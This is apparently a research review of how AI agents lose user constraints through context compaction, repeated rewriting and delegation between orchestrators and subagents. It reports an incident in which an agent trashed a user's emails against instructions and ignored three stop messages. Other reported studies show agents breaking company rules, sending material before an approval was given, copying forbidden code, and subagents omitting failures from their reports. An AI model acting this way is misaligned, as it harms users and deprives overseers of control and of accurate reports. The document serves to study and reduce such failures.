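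Facts survived translation through French, German and Dutch much better than through Thai. Factuality fell fastest when each round passed the text through four other languages and used a mix of two models. After ten rounds, the factuality score, which is 1 when the original supports every claim, had fallen to 0.054. Prompts that forbade changes reduced the damage, as did a very low temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and few agents translate their instructions back and forth, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

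The follow-up, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), examined chains of 50 successive rephrasings. When models always chose the likeliest next word, the chains usually settled into one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the chains produced new wordings for much longer. Most of the models were again small or from 2024, but some sentences still recurred when the researchers alternated GPT-4o mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash. A chain may lose information before it settles, or preserve the meaning even while its wording keeps changing.

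Zeng's experiment more closely updates the work on facts, and with a strong model the collapse did not recur. The prompt may partly explain this. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of social simulations with language models, repeated a 15-agent telephone game by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which the agents were told to pass on information "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, similarity to the original message fell significantly faster. The decline did not differ significantly from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, although a test with 100 observations might miss a real difference. A high score in a telephone game may therefore reflect an instruction to be accurate that an ordinary handoff lacks.

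The critique also objects to chains such as those of Perez and colleagues, in which agents only paraphrase and have no memory of their own. This is a serious problem for simulating human gossip, but a less serious one for studying goal drift in AI agents, because a subagent with a fresh context also starts without memories of the conversation.

These games leave a gap in the evidence on goals. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with chains of language models, which studied attractors, cooperation and invented languages, and notes that none used known rules to measure how well knowledge of a task survived. Zeng's briefs did contain prohibitions, but the grader checked only whether the text still included them, not whether a model followed them.

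### Additions that look like help

Rewrites can also add to a goal, because a model trying to be useful may fill the gaps in a short request with details that are usually right. Suppose a developer asks for "fix the login bug" and allows edits only in the auth folder. A rewrite turns the request into "fix the login bug and update the documentation". Many developers would welcome the addition, but here the documentation may be outside the auth folder. The next reader may treat the extra task as part of the original request and plan for it.

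Additions accumulate as losses do. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of adding an unrequested requirement, and later writers keep whatever they receive, the goal has a 65% chance of containing at least one addition after ten rewrites. Requiring writers to copy everything faithfully prevents losses but also makes additions permanent.

Zeng tested this permanence by replacing a person's name with a wrong one halfway through chains run by the small Qwen model. The wrong name survived three more rewrites in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In matching chains without the error, the correct name survived in 86% to 100%. Nothing else in the brief revealed the right name, so no later model could have worked it out. An invented requirement would probably last just as long if nothing else in the brief contradicted it.

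People reading the final text may not object either. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gave human readers either original content or content that AI models had rewritten 100 times, and concluded that readers may miss the changes or even reward them. A brief with extra steps can look more thorough than the developer's three sentences, so a reviewer who hasn't seen the original might prefer it.

In *Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering*, Geng, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn labels such as an emotion or an accent into written instructions for a synthetic voice. They examined 800 rewrites by hand. Half came from free rewriting and half from a stricter procedure that fixed the speaker's viewpoint and the sentence pattern and required every label to appear.

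| What went wrong | Free rewriting | Constrained rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the line instead of describing how to speak | 18.3% | 7.1% |
| Took on a character instead of giving an instruction | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Changed an attribute, such as the emotion or accent | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Total | 40.4% | 15.4% |

Most of the errors occurred when a model did the job, or played a part in it, instead of only passing on the instruction. An orchestrator could make a similar mistake by deciding how to fix the login bug when the developer had asked only for a diagnosis. The 40.4% figure does not give a value of *p* for a coding agent's instructions, such as folder limits or approval steps, because the audit covered speech instructions after a single rewrite, and coding agents rarely have to perform dialogue.

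The researchers then had a second model compare each constrained rewrite with the original labels and discard those that seemed to have drifted. This reduced drift to roughly 5% but removed about 39% of the rewrites. The second model could detect a changed accent because it had the original label for comparison.

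## What does an agent lose when it summarises its own work?

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta. According to her account, which Willison reproduces, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote.

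Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it. Accounts of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

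The cause is not fully settled either. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files but was not sure she had found them all. Any that remained could have encouraged the agent to act. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent continued after three new messages. Experiments can separate these possibilities better than a single incident can.

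### From a full context to a summary

The harness starts compaction when the number of tokens in the context passes a threshold. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, the default is 90% of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Yue's test inbox was apparently too small to reach the threshold, so her successful trials could not have revealed the problem.

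Next, the harness sends the conversation, with a summarising prompt, to a model, which need not be the one doing the work. Inspect, for example, lets developers choose a different one. OpenClaw's prompt has a section headed "Constraints & Preferences", whereas Anthropic's default is a more general request for anything helpful. On Amazon's service, a developer's own prompt replaces the default completely, so a prompt for code snippets alone gives the model no reason to include anything else.

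The harness then replaces the old messages with the summary, and the agent continues from there. In the login example, the summary might be:

> The goal is to fix the login bug. Sessions expire early because two functions read the clock differently. One is fixed. The next steps are to fix the other, run the tests, and merge.

This summary is enough for an agent to finish the repair, but it omits both of the developer's constraints. If the other function is outside the auth folder, the agent has no reason to stop before editing it. When the context fills up again, a model summarises this summary and the newer work without access to the developer's first message.

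### How much survives one summary

Wang and colleagues designed their inbox experiment to resemble Yue's report. They used OpenClaw's summarising prompt and an inbox too large for the agent to read before compaction. The deletion tool did not ask for confirmation, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard. The agent deleted emails only after the summary. It did so in 30 of 100 sessions, or in 13 when the user's next message restated the constraint.

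Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the constraint, although the prompt had a section for it. One summary also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails, because it was following the task in its context rather than the one the user had set.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long chats, tool-using agent sessions and research sessions. Each constraint was in the first user message and explicitly applied to the rest of the session. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived compaction. GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was still present, and its judgments matched a human's on all 50 summaries checked.

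That average combines very different methods. One of the eight kept the last five turns and another deleted less informative words, instead of having a model write a summary. These two preserved almost none of the constraints, and the average without them is 23%. Summaries by small or open-weight models kept about 9% of constraints, while those by GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller commercial OpenAI model, kept about 50%. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in research sessions but only 6.7% in chats.

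The chats were an unusually hard case because the researchers had built each one by joining roughly 128 separate conversations on similar topics. A model could easily have assumed that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied. The 17% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a current product would retain in a coherent session, but it does show that a summary can remain useful for the task while omitting most of the instructions about how to do it.

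Wang and colleagues also calculated effective retention for a test in which gpt-oss-120b could reply freely or call tools, for example to send an email. It complied in 27.8% of cases when never told the constraint, 31.8% after a summary, and 99.7% when told again after the summary. The formula given earlier yields:

effective retention = (31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8) = 0.06

Almost a third of the responses complied with the constraint after the summary, but the summary preserved only about 6% of the constraint's effect. The test covered six constraints with easily observed effects and excluded responses that the judge found unclear.

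### Length and position

Summaries grow little as conversations get longer. When Wang and colleagues increased the context from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries that gpt-oss-120b wrote with OpenClaw's prompt grew only from 533 to 631 tokens on average in agent sessions. The summaries had to cover ten times as much material in almost the same space. Retention of instructions in these sessions reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the context grew.

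The position of the constraint mattered too. This table shows how often the same model and prompt retained a constraint in agent sessions.

| Where the user stated the constraint | 50,000-token context | 100,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to distance from the summarising prompt, which comes at the end of the context. Halving the context brings the first message much closer to the prompt but hardly moves the last one, and retention improved accordingly. People often set limits at the start of a task, where a summary is most likely to omit them.

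Users can make a constraint somewhat more likely to survive summarisation. Repeating it helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions. In agent sessions with OpenClaw's prompt, labelling a constraint as important raised retention from 24% to 38% when the user had not specified how long it applied. Developers can also change the summarising prompt. In the chats, adding a request to preserve every continuing constraint raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for a smaller Qwen model. Storing constraints separately from the summary worked much better, and a later section examines this approach.

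### When a missing rule leads to a violation

In each test episode in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), an agent received a company rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, worked through ordinary tasks, and then received a request that it could not fulfil without breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so the violation counts did not depend on a model's judgement.

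Chen tested seven models on nine rules under seven conditions, with three repetitions of each combination, for 1,323 episodes. No model broke a rule when the rule was in view and there was no compaction. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of 189 episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1.

The models took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes when Chen left out the rule altogether, and in none when Chen put it back after compaction. With these figures, Wang and colleagues' formula gives an effective retention of about 36%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rules more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never received them (37%). Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but each figure comes from 27 episodes, so the difference could be due to chance.

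The 30% figure also reflects deliberately tight summaries. In a separate test, Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15. The share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A product that allows longer summaries may do much better. But the problem also appeared outside Chen's own harness. With the summariser from LangMem, a toolkit for agent memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

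**Company rules and safety norms.** Compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write only in English, and by 6 points for general safety norms, such as a ban on deleting a live database. This difference suggests that the limits most at risk of being broken are those a model would not guess, such as the developer's rule about the auth folder. It is not evidence that summaries preserve safety norms better, because models often refuse such dangerous requests without any rule and so may behave safely even when a summary has dropped the norm.

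Many harnesses keep the system prompt intact during compaction. When Chen put the company rules there, compaction did not increase violations. It increased them by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. The findings on compaction therefore apply mainly to limits that people set during a conversation or that the agent reads while working.

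Shortening the history by keeping only recent messages led to violations in 38% of episodes. A method that always kept the oldest turn led to none, because that turn contained the rule, but this method would not protect a limit that a user added halfway through.

Chen tested whether GLM-5.1 breaks a rule because its summary leaves the rule out. The model never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, the model broke it in 60% of cases. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the rate returned to zero. Since only the rule changed between the two summaries, this is strong evidence that its absence caused the violations.

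A larger comparison by Chen supports the same conclusion, though it relies on a model to judge whether the rule survived in the shortened context. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the judge found it there, and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. The judging was less reliable than in Wang and colleagues' study. When Chen had three other models judge 81 episodes, one marked every rule as missing, and pairs of judges agreed in only 62% to 83% of cases. Some episodes in the comparison also included outside text intended to interfere with the summary, which Chen found can cause a summary to drop a rule.

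### The writer of the summary and its reader

An agent may break a rule after compaction because the summary left the rule out or because the agent handled the summary badly. To separate these causes, Chen had each of three models write summaries for itself and the other two. The table shows how often the agent broke one of the five company rules.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
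|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

On average, agents broke the rule in 9% of episodes when GLM wrote the summary, 53% when Claude did and 60% when DeepSeek did. Averages varied less between agents, from 29% for Claude to 55% for DeepSeek. GLM's apparent resistance to compaction came mainly from its own summaries, which kept the rules. When GLM worked from a summary by DeepSeek, it broke them more than half the time.

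The choice of agent still affected the violation rate. DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of episodes when DeepSeek was the agent, but in only 33% when Claude was. Each figure comes from 15 episodes, so small differences mean little. But the gap between GLM's summaries and the others is large, which suggests that developers should test the model that writes the summaries as carefully as the one that acts on them.

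### What happens over repeated summaries

Long tasks can require many compactions. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds. Salle and colleagues followed much longer runs of the program-rebuilding task described earlier. The first message told the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to produce an original implementation. After compaction, those rules remained in the context only if the summary repeated them.

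On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules were missing, and a researcher checked 110 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed closely, but where they differed, Sonnet had usually counted a rule as present when the researcher had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

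The survival formula from the previous section predicts a faster loss. If 0.92 of three rules disappear in one summary, each rule has a 69% chance of surviving it. If every later summary carried the same independent risk, then:

rules missing after ten summaries = 3 × (1 − 0.693¹⁰) = 2.9

The observed figure of 1.93 is lower partly because the models differed greatly. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose, for illustration, that half the runs use a model with a 60% chance of losing each surviving rule at every summary, and half use one with a 1% chance. Then an average of 0.92 rules are missing after one summary but only 1.64 after ten, because half the runs still have nearly all their rules.

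The three rules here were lost at similar rates, though some rules may survive summarising better than others. In a subset of runs that Salle and colleagues used to study violations, the ban on copying was missing from 77% of summaries, the internet ban from 79%, and the requirement for original work from 82%. A rule might also be more likely to survive once one summary has stated it clearly, because the next model can copy the wording. Similarly, in Zeng's chains, most of the loss in some formats occurred in the first rewrite.

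The rise from 0.92 to 1.93 may overstate how much each run lost after its first summary. Only long runs reach a tenth compaction, and some models reached it more often than others. At the lowest threshold, across all the benchmarks, Opus compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The later averages therefore probably include a larger share of summaries by the models that dropped the most rules.

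### What the losses did to the work

These omissions had little visible effect on the quality of the work. Opus and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, even though the lower threshold meant many more summaries. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents' progress was saved in files they could reread. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse, with its score for reproducing research papers falling from about 0.60 with later compaction to 0.38 at the lowest threshold. A good task score is therefore weak evidence that the agent still has the limits it was given.

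It is less clear whether the missing rules led to cheating. Opus usually began cheating before its first summary, while the GPT models did so in only 1 of their 21 rule-breaking runs. But the GPT models' summaries almost always omitted most of the rules, so most of their violations would have followed an omission even if the omissions had no effect.

Salle and colleagues tested whether agents break a rule more often after a summary drops it. They considered only runs with no violation before the first compaction, and checked whether the agent broke each rule before the next summary. The agent broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the latest summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

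This result is compatible with Chen's much higher rates, because Chen ended every episode with a request for the forbidden action, while an agent rebuilding a program could often continue without copying anything or going online. A lost rule does the most harm when something later in the task gives the agent a reason to break it.

### Which instructions disappear from real sessions

Salle and colleagues' 44 real coding sessions show what users might lose in practice. The next summary dropped 19% of the 269 constraints that were still active at the time. The losses depended strongly on the kind of instruction:

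- Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build.
- They dropped 35.9% of process instructions, which specify how the agent should work.
- They dropped 36.8% of scope exclusions, which specify what the agent must leave alone.

In the login example, "Show me the change before you merge it" is a process instruction, and "Edit nothing outside the auth folder" is a scope exclusion. Both belong to the categories that summaries omitted most often. A likely reason is that finished code shows many of the features a user asked for, but not which files the user wanted left alone. Salle and colleagues also suggest that models writing summaries favour what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing its limits.

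The exact percentages depend on which model is the judge. With a second judge model, from a different company, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. Process instructions and scope exclusions switched places when ranked by loss, but feature requirements still had the lowest loss. The two judges agreed on 89% of the constraints.

Summaries of the real sessions kept about 80% of constraints overall, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' test. The real constraints concerned work still in progress, whereas Wang and colleagues built many of their contexts by joining separate conversations on similar topics. The real sessions are the better guide to ordinary coding, but they still suggest that a single summary may omit about a third of users' limits on how the agent works or what it touches.

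### Do prohibitions fade without a summary?

An agent may also stop following a rule that is still in its context, unchanged. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that as a conversation grows, agents become less likely to obey prohibitions but keep following requirements to include something.

Gamage gave models a file containing eight formatting rules and had them investigate a simulated software failure. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked whether it followed the rules. The full study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials, but rule-by-rule results were available for only four. Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline.

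| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Compliance with the bans on bullet points and code blocks fell sharply, but compliance with three other prohibitions stayed high. For Qwen 3.5, the steep decline was again in compliance with the bullet-point ban, and the required audit tag appeared in fewer than half the reports at every length. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules almost perfectly throughout.

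Gamage suggests that the model pays less attention to the rules as other text accumulates, but did not measure attention. Another possibility is that the model imitates its earlier answers. An answer that includes the incident number gives the model a clear example to copy. An answer without bullet points is a less obvious example of following the ban on them, and an answer with bullet points is an example of breaking it. It also remains untested whether a ban on revealing passwords would fade as the ban on bullet points did.

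Wang and colleagues provide separate evidence that a constraint can lose much of its influence in a long session even when nobody removes it. They gave gpt-oss-120b full agent sessions of about 100,000 tokens, with a constraint in the first message and no compaction. The model chose the compliant response 65.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% when it was never given the constraint and 98.3% when the constraint was repeated after a summary. For two smaller models, including the constraint in the full session raised compliance by less than two percentage points.

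However, fading alone cannot explain the inbox experiment. The agent deleted nothing while its context grew to 100,000 tokens, and began deleting only after a summary had shortened it. If length had been the main problem, the summary should have helped. Chen's test with GLM-5.1 is also hard to explain by fading, because restoring one rule to a short summary eliminated the violations.

A summary can delete a limit set in the first message, and a limit that survives can still lose influence as later text accumulates. Keeping the first message word for word would prevent only the deletion. Restating the limit near the end of the context addresses both problems, though not completely, as the inbox experiment showed.

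## What happens to a task when one agent hands it to another?

When an orchestrator hands part of a task to a subagent, it has to decide which facts and limits belong in the brief, whereas a summary after compaction is meant to cover all of the earlier work. The subagent makes a similar decision about what to report when it finishes. Information lost from the brief changes what the subagent tries to do, and omissions from the report give the orchestrator, and eventually the principal, a false picture of the work.

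### What crosses in each direction

When the orchestrator built by Ruan and colleagues delegates a subtask, it fills in a form that requires only an instruction and a choice of model. The form has no field for limits, so an orchestrator could submit a valid form for the login bug that never mentions the auth folder.

Zhu and colleagues call the link between the two agents a prompt rather than a "typed contract", which is a fixed format that a program can check. A program could reject a contract with an empty entry for limits, but it can't easily tell when a paragraph of prose leaves out a limit. The advantage of a prompt is that the orchestrator can delegate anything it can describe, without knowing how the subagent works.

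An orchestrator can also attach files to a task. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that translate mathematics into a form a computer can check. Their orchestrator can give a subagent read-only notes, such as a style guide or a list of statements already known to be false. A subagent could receive a developer's rules word for word in the same way, as long as the orchestrator attached them.

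According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a brief should state the exact question, the permitted sources, tools and actions, the answer format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The invented brief for the login bug that ended "Run the tests, then merge the fix" listed no forbidden files and no conditions for stopping.

The principal's own wording also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incompletely specified tasks, found that unclear constraints weakened compliance and that agents rarely asked about them. It advises users to state the limits first, then the result they want, then any helpful background. This advice follows from the findings, but the researchers did not test it.

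The subagent's report goes back through a similarly narrow channel. The table applies both directions to the login bug.

| Direction | What crosses | What stays behind | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | The brief and any attached files | The developer's messages and the orchestrator's reasons | The subagent edits the payment code because the brief did not rule it out |
| Up | The final message and any changed files | Failed attempts, tool results and doubts | The orchestrator reports a finished fix, although one test never ran |

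The orchestrator has as much trouble as the subagent noticing what it is missing, because it has no record of the subagent's work unless it inspects the files.

### How a book became a film

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that searched the web themselves with agents that delegated the searching. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the delegated set-ups, the orchestrator and its subagents were copies of the same model, and the orchestrator could not search.

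Each question asked for several independent facts of the same kind. The four datasets covered the publication years of books, the ages at which Nobel Prize winners received the award, countries' economic growth, and the launch years of products. Each dataset was designed to contain half older facts, which a model could have learned in training, and half facts from 2025 or 2026, which became available after the models' training data ended.

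The table gives the average share of facts that the models got right in each of the four set-ups.

| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools: one agent answers from memory | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent: one agent searches and answers | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation: the orchestrator delegates what it does not know | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation: the orchestrator must delegate every part | 0.77 | 0.66 |

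Forced delegation did as well as a single agent on older facts but 9 percentage points worse on newer ones. A shortage of searches does not explain the gap. Each subagent call allowed only two searches, but the delegated set-ups could make up to twice as many in total as the single agent.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. On newer growth figures, GPT-5 fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 with forced delegation, while Claude rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight tests. Across all models and datasets, forced delegation was worse than a single agent in 21 of 32 comparisons, better in 10 and equal in one. Some of these comparisons rest on as few as 12 questions.

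One cause was that orchestrators added details to the briefs. A question about books asked for "the release year for each of the following" and listed five titles, without calling them books. One title was *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. GPT-5, the orchestrator, told its subagent to find out when "the most notable film or short film" with exactly that title came out. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent was looking for a film. It guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its answer.

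This rewrite counts as drift under the test given earlier, because it changed what the subagent had to find and the user had neither authorised nor implied the change. Splitting up the question also removed a clue. The orchestrator could see that the other titles on the list were books, but the subagent saw only one title and a statement that it was a film.

In another case, the user wanted the year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked a subagent for the year of Lord Huron's song of the same name, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. Checking the subagent's work against its brief would not have revealed the error.

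Such additions were common. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 added the medium, such as "novel", to up to 98% of its briefs about older books. The next table shows that the medium it named was usually right for older books but almost always wrong for newer ones.

| GPT-5's set-up | Medium correct, older books | Medium correct, newer books |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, in its first search | 91% | 63% |
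| Forced delegation, in its first brief | 93% | 6% |
| Optional delegation, in its first brief | 76% | 4% |

GPT-5 named an author much less often for newer books, which suggests that it partly detected gaps in its information, but it kept adding other details. Whichever model was the orchestrator, any author it named for a newer book was wrong.

Single agents also added details to their searches, but less often than orchestrators added them to briefs. A single agent that searches for a film and finds a novel can see that the film was its own assumption, whereas a subagent receives that assumption as part of its task. The experiment's instructions may have encouraged orchestrators to add details, because they required each subproblem to be "self-contained".

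Banning orchestrators from adding information to a task would also block helpful additions. In one question about a book called *Sebring*, the orchestrator correctly added the author's name, Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right book. A better brief would include the name with a note that the orchestrator had added it and that the subagent should check it.

The experiment shows that a brief can change the task while looking clear and helpful, and that a subagent may follow it even when the evidence suggests otherwise. The results measure changes to the task rather than to the model's values, and nothing suggests that GPT-5 preferred films to books or wanted anything other than to answer the user's question. Because the questions set no limits on how to search, the experiment cannot show how often an orchestrator drops a prohibition.

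### Limits that no longer bind

A brief can also mention a limit without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one task, an agent had to send a summary to a vendor, but a security review had not approved it for sharing. A reviewer correctly identified the missing approval, but the handoff then called the approval "a formality" that someone would complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

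Sun and colleagues call this kind of condition a blocker because it rules out an action until someone resolves it. They ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. Each episode began with a correct review. One model call then wrote the handoff, and a second call chose an action without seeing the full policy. The table shows how often the handoff weakened or lost the blocker, and how often the second call chose a forbidden action.

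| How the handoff treated the blocker | Weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept the structured format | 27.8% | 0% |
| Absorbed it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Followed repeated descriptions of the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferred responsibility for it | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

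Repeated compression damaged the most handoffs, but deferring responsibility led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. A possible reason is that an agent with a vague record may still hesitate, while an agent whose handoff leaves the problem to someone else has a reason to go ahead.

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair damaged handoffs. They reused 64 of them in two executor set-ups, giving 128 runs per condition. Without repairs, the agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four pieces of information: that the agent must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do instead. When they restored everything except the instruction to stop, the rate was 7.0%.

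In a separate test with fresh handoffs, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. For the login bug, this suggests that "do not merge" would protect the developer's decision much better than "the developer has not reviewed this yet".

A prompt telling the receiving agent to check for authorisation also worked. The mildest version cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But the prompt did not repair the damaged handoff, so another agent that received the same handoff without such a prompt could still make the mistake.

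The percentages are not estimates for ordinary office work, because Sun and colleagues designed several of the conditions to put pressure on the blocker, and their default rules told the receiving agent that a mere caveat need not stop it. The experiment is more useful for showing that a check of retention has to look for the requirement itself, not only a keyword. A search for "approval" would have found the word in the vendor handoff, even though the requirement to get approval first was gone.

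Zeng tested chains of rewrites and found that strong models can pass on facts almost intact. A heavier load at each step changed their accuracy by no more than 1.8 points. An orchestrator also has to decide how firmly to state each limit.

### Loss on the way up

An agent working alone sees the error when a web page fails to load and can look elsewhere, but an orchestrator learns of the error only if its subagent reports it. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' examples, an orchestrator told a subagent to take growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked the request. The subagent did not mention this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block.

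On questions where a site refused access, single agents got about 73% of the facts right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The comparison is imperfect because the set-ups did not encounter errors on the same questions, and subagents encountered them more often. But the results are consistent with agents recovering better from errors they can see.

Stojanovska and colleagues tested whether telling subagents to report every page they could not open would improve accuracy on the newer growth figures.

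| Model and set-up | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 improved but stayed far below the 0.89 it achieved as a single agent, and gpt-oss-120b got worse. A second instruction, not to repeat equivalent searches, had little effect. The share of repeats among consecutive searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Passing the subagent's whole record to the orchestrator would prevent the loss, but it would also fill the orchestrator's context, which delegation was supposed to avoid.

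An orchestrator may also reject a correct report. In one case, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator, gpt-oss-120b, put the year at 2022 and wrote, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators questioned or rejected no more than 0.3% of correct answers. They more often sent out the same task again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. Repeating a task wastes effort but doesn't necessarily change the result.

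Reports are probably hardest to write when the subagent has learned something from experience. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, agents had to work out rules for themselves and then pass them on in notes, and all six models tested lost something in the handoff. A subagent that spends an hour learning how a project's login code behaves faces a similar problem when it has to condense what it learned into one message.

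### Where several reports meet

Orchestrators often send out several subagents and then combine their answers. A limit that appears in only one of the reports has to survive the combining. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, tested this as part of a set of 900 tasks in software engineering, the running of computer systems, and data engineering. The benchmark has four measures:

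- **Tracer durability** is how far a marker, planted with the first agent, travels towards the last one.
- **Instruction decay** is how often an agent breaks a rule after other agents encourage it to.
- **Consensus pollution** is how often agents treat a planted falsehood as true.
- **Leakage containment** is how much private information from one task turns up in the next.

Only tracer durability measures whether information survives being passed on. The tracer was a code such as CONTAINER-SECURITY-REGISTRY-SCAN-2024, which stood for a rule that software must come from an approved source. A program searched each agent's output for the exact code. Depending on the task, the agents formed a single line, a branching tree, or a network in which several branches met at one agent. The table shows how far the tracer travelled on average, as a percentage of the full distance.

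| Model | Line | Branching tree | Merging branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4% | 91.1% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% | 76.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9% | 77.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 20.7% |

Every model did worst where branches merged, but the tracer always reached the end when all the agents could message one another directly. How the agents were connected accounted for 7% to 40% of the variation in tracer durability, depending on the model. The other three measures depended on the connections much less consistently.

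To find where the tracers disappeared, Mazumder and colleagues examined the 90 runs with merging branches in which the tracer did not reach the end. In 47, at least one report included the tracer, but the agent that combined the reports left it out. In 22, the tracer never reached that agent, almost always because the first agent had not written it in any message. In the other 21, a later agent dropped it.

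In one of the 47 cases, a report listed the approved-source rule as a "Critical Security Constraint". The combining agent wrote a complete plan for installing the software but omitted the rule. Someone who checked only whether the plan was complete would have had no reason to object.

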